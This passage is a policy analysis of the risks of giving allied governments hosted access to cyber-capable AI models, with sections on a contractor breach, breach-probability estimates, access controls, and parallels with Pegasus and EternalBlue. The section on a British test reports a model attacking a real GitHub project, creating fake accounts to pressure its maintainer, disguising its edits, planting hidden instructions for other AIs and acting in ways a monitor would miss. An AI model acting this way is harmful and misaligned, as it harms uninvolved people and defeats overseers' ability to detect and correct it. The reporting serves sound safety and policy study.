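Military reuse is much more likely, partly because small countries defend themselves with mixed teams. Ireland, a NATO partner but not a member, put more than 90 people in a Dublin barracks for Cyber Coalition. They came from the regular and reserve forces, the national cyber agency, the health service, the electricity company ESB and the Massachusetts National Guard. Mixed teams make sense for defence, since a real attack on the grid would involve all of these groups. But if an ESB engineer found a flaw using a model under a civilian licence, the soldiers in the same room would know about it too.

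The access covers NATO's core institutions, not the national agencies of its 32 members, but findings can still reach those governments because the NATO agency has to warn members about flaws in software they all use. NATO relies on individual members for offensive cyber operations, so the warnings also go to the governments that run the hacking units. OpenAI acknowledges in its principles that some American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". It planned to judge each government separately, but it can't do that for a warning that goes to all 32 members.

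NATO could reduce this risk by telling the software's maker first and NATO members only when a fix is ready. Members would then have little time to turn the warning into an attack. But their networks would stay exposed for days or weeks while one NATO agency knew about the flaw. This delay is probably acceptable for a flaw that nobody else seems to have found, but not for one that Russian hackers are already using.

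## Leaks, theft and accidents after access was granted

An agency that uses a model only for defense, as promised, can still lose control of it if outsiders take over the agency's accounts or the model does something nobody asked for. In April, outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor, and in July, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a British test. American officials also suspected that a China-linked group had obtained a Mythos model, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

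### The contractor breach

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source who feared reprisal. The group also supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

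The group got in with the login of a forum member who worked for an outside company that evaluates Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) reported that they guessed the model's online location using details from an earlier leak at Mercor, a company that works for AI developers. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment, according to The Next Web. Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine aurait accédé au modèle IA* says the group had access for two full weeks before Anthropic noticed and cut it off. Anthropic's statement referred to "a report claiming unauthorised access", so the company may have learned about the breach from journalists.

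The breach almost certainly happened. It is less certain that the group did not use the model for hacking, because that claim comes from the same anonymous person and only Anthropic's logs could confirm or refute it.

The outsiders did not get in through a Glasswing partner. A developer's own contractors can also leak access, so the number of partners understates how many organisations could do so. An allied agency that shared its access with a contractor would create the same weakness.

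### The suspected Chinese access

Albergotti's report about a China-linked group relied on one unnamed person, who said the group's suspected access was part of the reason for the export order. According to Fortune (2026), officials suspected the group of using the bypass Amazon had found, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Clubic notes that David Sacks did not mention China when he wrote publicly about the bypass.

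The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) named the model as Mythos 5, with the caveat "if confirmed". The reported details fit Fable 5 better, because the public could use Fable 5 from 9 to 12 June and Amazon's technique bypassed its safeguards. If the group used that technique, it may not have needed an approved partner's account.

The White House threatened export controls over Chinese access before either model launched. That threat presumably concerned Mythos Preview, so officials may have had two separate suspicions, or reporters may have merged different stories. Either way, the suspicion of a leak influenced policy but has not been confirmed. None of these reports names an allied government as the route.

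### The British test in July

In July, AISI was comparing two simulated networks. It ran seven models 122 times in total, each time on a hacking challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. The models had internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do.

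On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the test within an hour, but the incident had begun on 25 July. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people and organisations, spread across 10 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

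In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent malicious files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to pick up. One copy of the model offered in public messages to work with other copies on the same challenge, and later copies found and reused its accounts.

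The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it. AISI had given the model internet access, so the model had not broken out of its test environment.

AISI gave several reasons for the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI had also not told the models to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed.

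Anthropic at first emphasised the test conditions. It said the tests were "deliberately permissive" and that it had found no evidence of an escape, according to Gökmen (2026), in *AI models used fake identities to target real people during testing*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also notes that the safeguards used for general releases were off. But Anthropic's own replays suggest that the model was a large part of the problem. When restarted from one point in the record of the worst run, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

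AISI ran its own replays, in which a simulator generated the responses to the model's actions and nothing reached the internet. During long tasks, Mythos 5 works from a summary of what it has done so far. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, edited that summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 included, the model still attacked every time. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

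When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it often agreed that the attack would harm a real person, but during the task it often argued on weak evidence that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers use such files too.

Järviniemi and colleagues found the same gap between words and actions in six of the seven models they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 did better, perhaps partly because it suspected the researchers were testing it. The models could have behaved differently on the real internet.

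These results matter for allies because a partner government could use the model under similar conditions. AISI stresses that the public never gets models in this configuration. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Glasswing partners receive Mythos 5 without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5. If an agency let the model test the agency's own network with an open internet connection, it would come close to repeating AISI's set-up. If the model then attacked a company in another country, the attack would come from a government's machines, and the victim might reasonably blame that government.

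The accident isn't good evidence that allied governments are unusually careless, because AI developers and their partners have accidents too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests built by an outside partner. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration, the models did.

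AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI could resume most evaluations, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring of each test. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI during the pause, so the incident may have contributed to that decision, though the White House's request is the more likely reason.

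### Which risks grow with one more ally

Giving another allied agency access increases the risk of stolen credentials, because it adds staff accounts, machines that hold access keys and perhaps contractors. Foreign hackers already try to break into ministries and intelligence services, though these organisations probably guard their accounts better than the average software supplier does.

The risk of misuse by the recipient rises mainly if the agency, unlike ENISA, works alongside a hacking unit that could reuse its exploits.

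Theft of the model's weights would be the most damaging of these events, because the developer could never cut off the thief's access. Giving an ally hosted access hardly changes this risk, because the weights stay on the developer's or cloud provider's systems. The security of those systems matters far more than the number of allies using the model. Installing the model on government machines adds more risk, because the weights could be stolen from each installation.

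In distillation, a developer sends a very large number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an industrial scale.

A rival that wants to copy a model by training on its answers rarely needs an ally's account, because it can use ordinary customer accounts for general models, including Fable 5. But Fable 5's safeguards hold back most of its answers about hacking, so a stolen Mythos account would be especially useful for copying that skill. Giving one more ally access therefore adds a little to this risk, mainly because its credentials could be stolen. The rival's advantage would also be temporary, because downloadable models are only months behind closed ones.

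### The chance of at least one breach

The risk of stolen credentials grows with the number of partners. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each partner has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* partners get through the year safely is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Partners | Stage of Project Glasswing | Chance of at least one breach | Expected breaches per year | Chance if each partner's risk is 0.1% |
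|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | April 2026 | 39.5% | 0.5 | 4.9% |
| 120 | The expansion the White House opposed | 70.1% | 1.2 | 11.3% |
| 200 | After the June expansion | 86.6% | 2.0 | 18.1% |

If each partner has a 1% chance of a breach per year, adding the 51st partner raises the chance of at least one breach by 0.6 percentage points, and adding the 201st raises it by only about 0.13. The later increase is smaller because a breach is already likely, but each new partner still adds 0.01 to the expected number of breaches per year. If each of the 27 EU member states added one agency to a list of 200, the expected number would rise from 2.0 to 2.27 per year.

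The answer depends heavily on the 1% figure, which is invented. Real partners also differ in risk. A national cyber agency that issues physical security keys is probably a smaller risk than a company with thousands of engineers. If so, refusing allies excludes some of the safest partners.

Partners' risks are also linked. Many partners use the same cloud providers and login software, so one flaw could expose several at once. For a given average risk, this makes a year with no breach more likely but means more breaches in a bad year. The formula also leaves out contractors, and the one confirmed leak came through a contractor.

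The calculation also treats every breach as equally bad. A developer can end a breach of hosted access by closing the account, so the harm depends on how soon somebody notices. The calculation leaves out the benefits of access too. Each partner also fixes flaws, and an ally that finds a serious one in widely used software makes the other partners safer. A developer would need to compare the harm from an extra 0.01 breaches per year with the benefit of those fixes, and both are hard to estimate.

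### Controls on hosted access

A developer can lower these risks without shortening its list of approved users. Besides logging requests, scanning them for misuse and closing accounts, it can cap how much each account uses. A cap slows down anyone using the model's outputs to train another model, and limits what someone using a stolen account can do before anyone notices. The developer can also give each person a named account and accept connections only from approved network addresses, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber.

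The outsiders in April used a real contractor's login. Named accounts would have shown whose login it was but would not have stopped a member willing to share it. A location rule might have kept the outsiders out, unless they could also connect through the contractor's network. Revoking access did work once Anthropic knew what had happened.

Usage limits are hard to set for a large customer. At NATO's communications agency, for example, a limit low enough to hinder someone training another model on the outputs would probably also stop much of the agency's work. The developer would have to look for unusual patterns instead, such as a sudden surge of questions unrelated to the agency's own software.

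Logs are useful only if a person or program notices the problem in them. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. AISI's alarm about Tor traffic stopped the test three days after the behaviour began. Järviniemi and colleagues also point to an earlier incident that Anthropic had analysed, in which one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's actions because the model's false reasoning made them look justified. An ally should therefore have its own monitoring as well.

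These controls are a minor burden for a hospital regulator but a serious problem for an intelligence agency, because its requests reveal what it is interested in. If an analyst asks the model to look for flaws in one old version of a particular router, someone who reads the log may be able to guess which foreign network the agency wants to enter. Named accounts also identify the staff involved, and location rules reveal where they work.

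The agency would also have to assume that the US government could see the logs, because the developer has to obey American courts. The government could learn which flaws an ally has found and is keeping secret, and could then fix them or use them itself. Britain would probably lose least, since it already shares a lot of intelligence with the United States. France, which is outside the Five Eyes partnership, would have more to hide. Hackers from other countries would want the logs too, and one break-in at the developer could expose several agencies' secrets.

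The agency and the developer can compromise on logging. The agency could give its staff code numbers and keep the list of real names. The developer could instead delete requests after a few days, or never store them, as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing seems to allow. But every reduction in logging makes a stolen account harder to spot, so a developer that took two weeks to stop a breach has good reason to refuse.

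An intelligence agency may therefore be best off using hosted models only for work it would not mind the US government seeing, such as searching for flaws in widely used open-source software, and using downloadable models for the rest.

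## Earlier experience with Pegasus, cyber export rules and leaked NSA tools

Allied agencies have had cyber-capable models for less than a year, which is too short to learn much about how governments handle them. Governments have bought, built and lost other hacking tools for far longer. The best-documented case is Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, because the European Parliament spent more than a year investigating how EU governments used it.

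### How Israel licensed Pegasus

Pegasus lets its operator remotely break into a phone, read its messages and files, and switch on its microphone and camera. Unlike an ordinary wiretap, which picks up only new calls, it also gives access to old messages and files, so a judge who approves one month of surveillance can't really limit police to material from that month.

NSO could not sell Pegasus abroad without Israel's approval. According to the European Parliament's *Report of the investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration* (2023), an agency of the Israeli defence ministry issued the export licences, and buyers had to sign an end-use certificate. The wording Israel adopted in December 2021 commits buyers to use such tools only against terrorism and serious crime. NSO's contracts added human rights clauses and let the company suspend customers who broke them. For some years,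 an ethics committee could also refuse sales that the law allowed. The investment firm that then owned NSO claimed the committee had turned down tens of millions of dollars' worth of sales.

These checks look stricter than OpenAI's checks on allied agencies, which can get access without a ministry's licence. But Israel automatically treated every EU member state as meeting EU standards, without assessing each one. NSO sold Pegasus to 22 users in 14 of those states.

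Diplomacy also influenced the licences. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that Pegasus sales helped Israel negotiate formal ties with Morocco, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. After Estonia made a down payment on a $30 million deal, a Russian defence official told Israel that Estonia planned to use Pegasus on Russian phones. Although Estonia had done nothing wrong, Israel's defence ministry barred it from targeting any Russian device, to protect Israel's relations with Moscow. A licence therefore depended on Israel's foreign policy as well as the buyer's trustworthiness, and Washington could treat requests for Mythos the same way.

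### What EU governments did with it

Poland bought Pegasus in 2017 for its anti-corruption bureau, using 25 million zlotys from a fund for victims of crime. Somebody hacked opposition senator Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019 while he was running his party's election campaign, according to the European Parliament's *Draft report of the Investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration* (2022). State television later broadcast material from his phone. Polish law required a court to approve surveillance, but the security services chose what judges saw and sometimes left out the target's name.

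Polish prosecutors count 578 people whom the services monitored with Pegasus up to 2022. They have recognised 44 victims and named nine suspects, according to Sega's *Премиерът на Полша е бил следен с шпионския софтуер Pegasus* (2026). Politicians from Law and Justice, the party then in power, say that courts authorised every use. Even if they did, their approval proves little, because the judges may not have known whose phones would be monitored.

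Pegasus was also used to target more than 300 Hungarians, among them journalists, lawyers and a former minister. In Spain, investigators could not establish who had authorised the spyware in 47 cases. The European Parliament's *Recommendation to the Council and the Commission* (2023), which passed by 411 votes to 97, found breaches of EU law in Poland, Hungary, Greece, Spain and Cyprus. The Greek scandal mostly concerned a rival product called Predator, and Parliament criticised Cyprus mainly because companies exported spyware from there.

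NSO eventually ended its contracts in two of the 14 countries. It did not name them, but the inquiry assumed they were Poland and Hungary. Two of 14 is a worrying share, though it counts only the cases in which NSO acted. NSO never made clear whether it had checked its customers' logs, and much of what the public knows came from journalists and researchers who examined victims' phones.

Polish officials also worry about what the supplier could see. On 2 December 2026 Prime Minister Donald Tusk alleged that NSO had had "full access" to the information Polish services collected with Pegasus. NSO has long denied any such role (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). Prosecutors said in October that data had left Poland and that NSO was technically able to read it, but they have not established that NSO did so (Antena 3, 2026, *Donald Tusk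 spune că israelienii din spatele programului spion „Pegasus*).

### Blacklisting and the WhatsApp case

On 3 November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on a blacklist that stops American companies from supplying it with technology. Israel tightened its export rules the next month and reportedly cut its list of eligible countries from 102 to 37. NSO later said it would sell only to NATO members. That limit would have excluded Morocco and Saudi Arabia but still allowed sales to Poland, Hungary and Spain.

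Whenever Israel tightened its rules, several companies moved their export departments to Europe, particularly Cyprus. Pegasus infections have also continued. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports the first infection of 2026 that Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has confirmed by examining a phone. Serbia is in neither the EU nor NATO, so if a Serbian agency was the operator, NSO either broke its own limit or never cut off an older customer.

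WhatsApp and its owner, Meta, sued NSO in 2019 over Pegasus attacks on about 1,400 devices. NSO argued that it only sold the tool and that governments chose the targets. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO itself had broken US hacking law, because the altered version of WhatsApp that its customers used sent messages through WhatsApp's servers, according to Engadget's *Judge finds spyware-maker NSO Group liable for attacks on WhatsApp users*. A jury awarded $167 million in punitive damages. Hamilton cut the total to about $4 million in October 2025 and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again, as Kovacs (2025) reports in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*.

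Meta announced in June, in *Fighting Spyware* (2026), that it had caught NSO creating test accounts on WhatsApp and wanted the court to hold NSO in contempt. Judge Hamilton refused on 16 October, finding that Meta had not given "clear and convincing evidence", according to *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026). Meta had held back details of how it detected the 23 accounts because it feared that publishing them would teach spyware companies to hide. Two weeks before Hamilton's ruling, a case against NSO by journalists from the Salvadoran news site El Faro also failed, though their lawyers plan to appeal.

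An AI developer that caught an allied agency breaking its terms would face the same problem as Meta if it had to prove the breach in public, but it could close the account without a judge's permission.

### Export rules for hacking tools

Israel decided on each Pegasus sale separately, while other countries tried to write a common rule. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 countries on export controls for weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning software that gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how it runs. The controls covered the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the know-how for developing it. They did not cover the software itself, so that researchers could still exchange samples.

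The Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed to put this into American law by requiring a licence for every destination except Canada. A security company in Boston would have needed one to send a testing tool to its London office. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, objected in a formal comment that the wording was vague and "will damage US cyber-defense companies and researchers" (Bratus, 2015). The campaign group Privacy International, which supported controls on spyware exports, disagreed, arguing in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the controls did not restrict researching, developing or selling exploits.

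The proposal did not cover exploits, but the critics had the stronger argument because it did cover know-how about how an attack works, which is much of what defenders share. Within about ten weeks, officials had promised a new version, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pardon the Intrusion* (2015), and the United States went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate. A workable American rule did not take effect until 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. By contrast, in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement for Anthropic's models ten days after an executive order on voluntary reviews.

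The 2022 rule requires licences for these tools but comes with a broad exception, which lawyers call ACE, for "authorized cybersecurity exports". The text is in the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*. It sorts recipients by country and then by what they do:

| Recipient | Can an exporter use ACE instead of getting a licence? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed or terrorism-listed country, such as Iran or North Korea | No |
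| Government bodies in "Group D" countries, such as China | No, apart from the next row |
| Government bodies in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan | Only for national incident response teams, and for police or courts that need traces of certain attacks |
| Private organisations in the Group D countries of most military concern | Mainly banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of US firms, or anyone for reporting flaws and responding to attacks |
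| Everyone else, including most allied governments | Yes |

The rule's definition of "government" includes state-owned airports and power companies, and firms in which a state controls at least 25% of the votes, but not hospitals. Cyprus is in the EU and Israel is one of the United States' closest partners, yet both fall into Group D. The rule allows their computer emergency response teams to receive tools that their defence ministries can't get without a licence.

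Exporters also can't use ACE, even for a close ally, if they know or have reason to know that somebody will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. An exporter could send CERT Polska a flaw-finding tool without a licence, but a Pegasus-style sale to Poland would need one even if a Polish court had approved the surveillance, because police who hack a suspect's phone don't have the owner's permission.

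These controls apply to tools "specially designed" for intrusion, so they probably do not cover Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol. It is less clear whether they cover GPT-6 Cyber. If Commerce had treated Mythos 5 as one of these tools in June, the exception would have let Anthropic supply most allied cyber agencies without a licence, whereas Lutnick's letter covered all of them.

### EternalBlue

The NSA is probably the most capable agency of its kind, and it still lost control of some of its best hacking tools. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network. It let an attacker take over any vulnerable machine they could reach, without a password or anyone clicking a link. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw.

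In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools, and on 14 April 2017 it released EternalBlue. Nobody has publicly established how the group got the tools. Microsoft had issued a fix a month before EternalBlue's release, presumably because the NSA had warned it after learning of the theft.

Some computers still lacked the fix on 12 May, when the WannaCry program began using EternalBlue to spread by itself from computer to computer, locking files and demanding a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries, and English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. NotPetya followed on 27 June, starting with a malicious update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide, by the White House's estimate, and Western governments blamed the Russian military.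 NotPetya used EternalBlue but also stole passwords, which let it reach machines that had the fix, so EternalBlue was responsible for only part of the damage.

A tool built by an American agency had helped attackers shut down an ally's hospitals and damage companies around the world within 11 weeks of being leaked. We can't tell from one case how often agencies lose such tools, but a smaller allied agency can hardly count on guarding its exploits better than the NSA did.

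Slow patching also contributes to the damage. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released its fix, so any company that takes more than three months to install critical patches, as many in ENISA's survey do, would still have been vulnerable. In November 2026, Portfolio's *Orosz hírszerzéshez köthető hackerek támadhattak mobiltelefonokra* (2026) described a similar case. DarkSword, an iPhone attack kit, worked only on phones whose owners hadn't installed existing fixes. Google had seen both spyware customers and suspected state hackers use it, and the security firm Sekoia linked a DarkSword campaign to Russian foreign intelligence.

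### Where the comparison holds

Nobody could take EternalBlue back once the Shadow Brokers had published it, whereas a developer that hosts its model can close an account within minutes. NSO's control over Pegasus was somewhere in between, since it could end a contract and phones change so often that a customer without updates would soon have a useless tool. Even so, Polish services used Pegasus for about five years. The power to cut off a customer does little to stop misuse if the supplier doesn't notice it, or doesn't want to. NSO has always told its customers that it can't see what they collect. A developer that agrees not to keep an ally's requests also limits what it can see of how the ally uses its model.

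Misuse of a model is also harder to recognise than misuse of Pegasus. Pegasus is only used to spy on phones, so a list of the phones an agency had targeted would have been enough to raise suspicion in Brejza's case. An agency's intentions are seldom clear from a log of its requests to a model.

However, a general model is much more useful for defence than Pegasus. Refusing Pegasus to Poland would not have made any Polish network less safe, but refusing OpenAI's models to CERT Polska might have left the MikroTik flaws undiscovered for longer. NSO also sold to police and intelligence services that wanted to break into phones, whereas most of the allied bodies known to have Mythos or Daybreak work to defend networks. The one-in-seven figure therefore probably overstates the risk with them, though it may be a fair guide to the risk with a signals intelligence agency that does both kinds of work.

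Hosted access most resembles the EternalBlue case in the exploits that the recipient keeps. Closing an agency's account doesn't delete the exploits it has already written with the model, and the agency can lose them as the NSA lost EternalBlue. An agency that once needed months of expert work to write one exploit may now be able to write dozens, so a thief could take far more. If the agency had access only to a flaw scanner such as Claude Security, a thief would have much less to take.

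### What an alliance does not predict

All five countries that the European Parliament criticised belong to the EU, and all but Cyprus belong to NATO. Membership may be a fair guide to whether a government will use a tool against its supplier's country, but it was a poor guide to whether the government would use it on its own senators and lawyers. Membership also doesn't distinguish between agencies within a state, such as CERT Polska and the Polish anti-corruption bureau that bought Pegasus.

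Warning signs about Poland were public before the sale. In 2014 the country's Constitutional Tribunal found its surveillance laws unconstitutional, and according to the European Parliament's draft report, a new police law in 2016 failed to correct them. After the 2015 election, the governing party also took over the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees the secret services, a post that traditionally went to the opposition. An Israeli official who looked into the anti-corruption bureau's oversight in 2017 would have had good reason to hesitate. OpenAI's question about who oversees an agency is therefore a better test than whether the agency's country is an ally.

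Congressional committees and a special court supervise the NSA, but their oversight did not prevent the theft of its EternalBlue exploit. To know whether an ally can keep its exploits safe, a developer has to inspect how the ally's intelligence agency stores them, and few agencies would let a foreign company do that.
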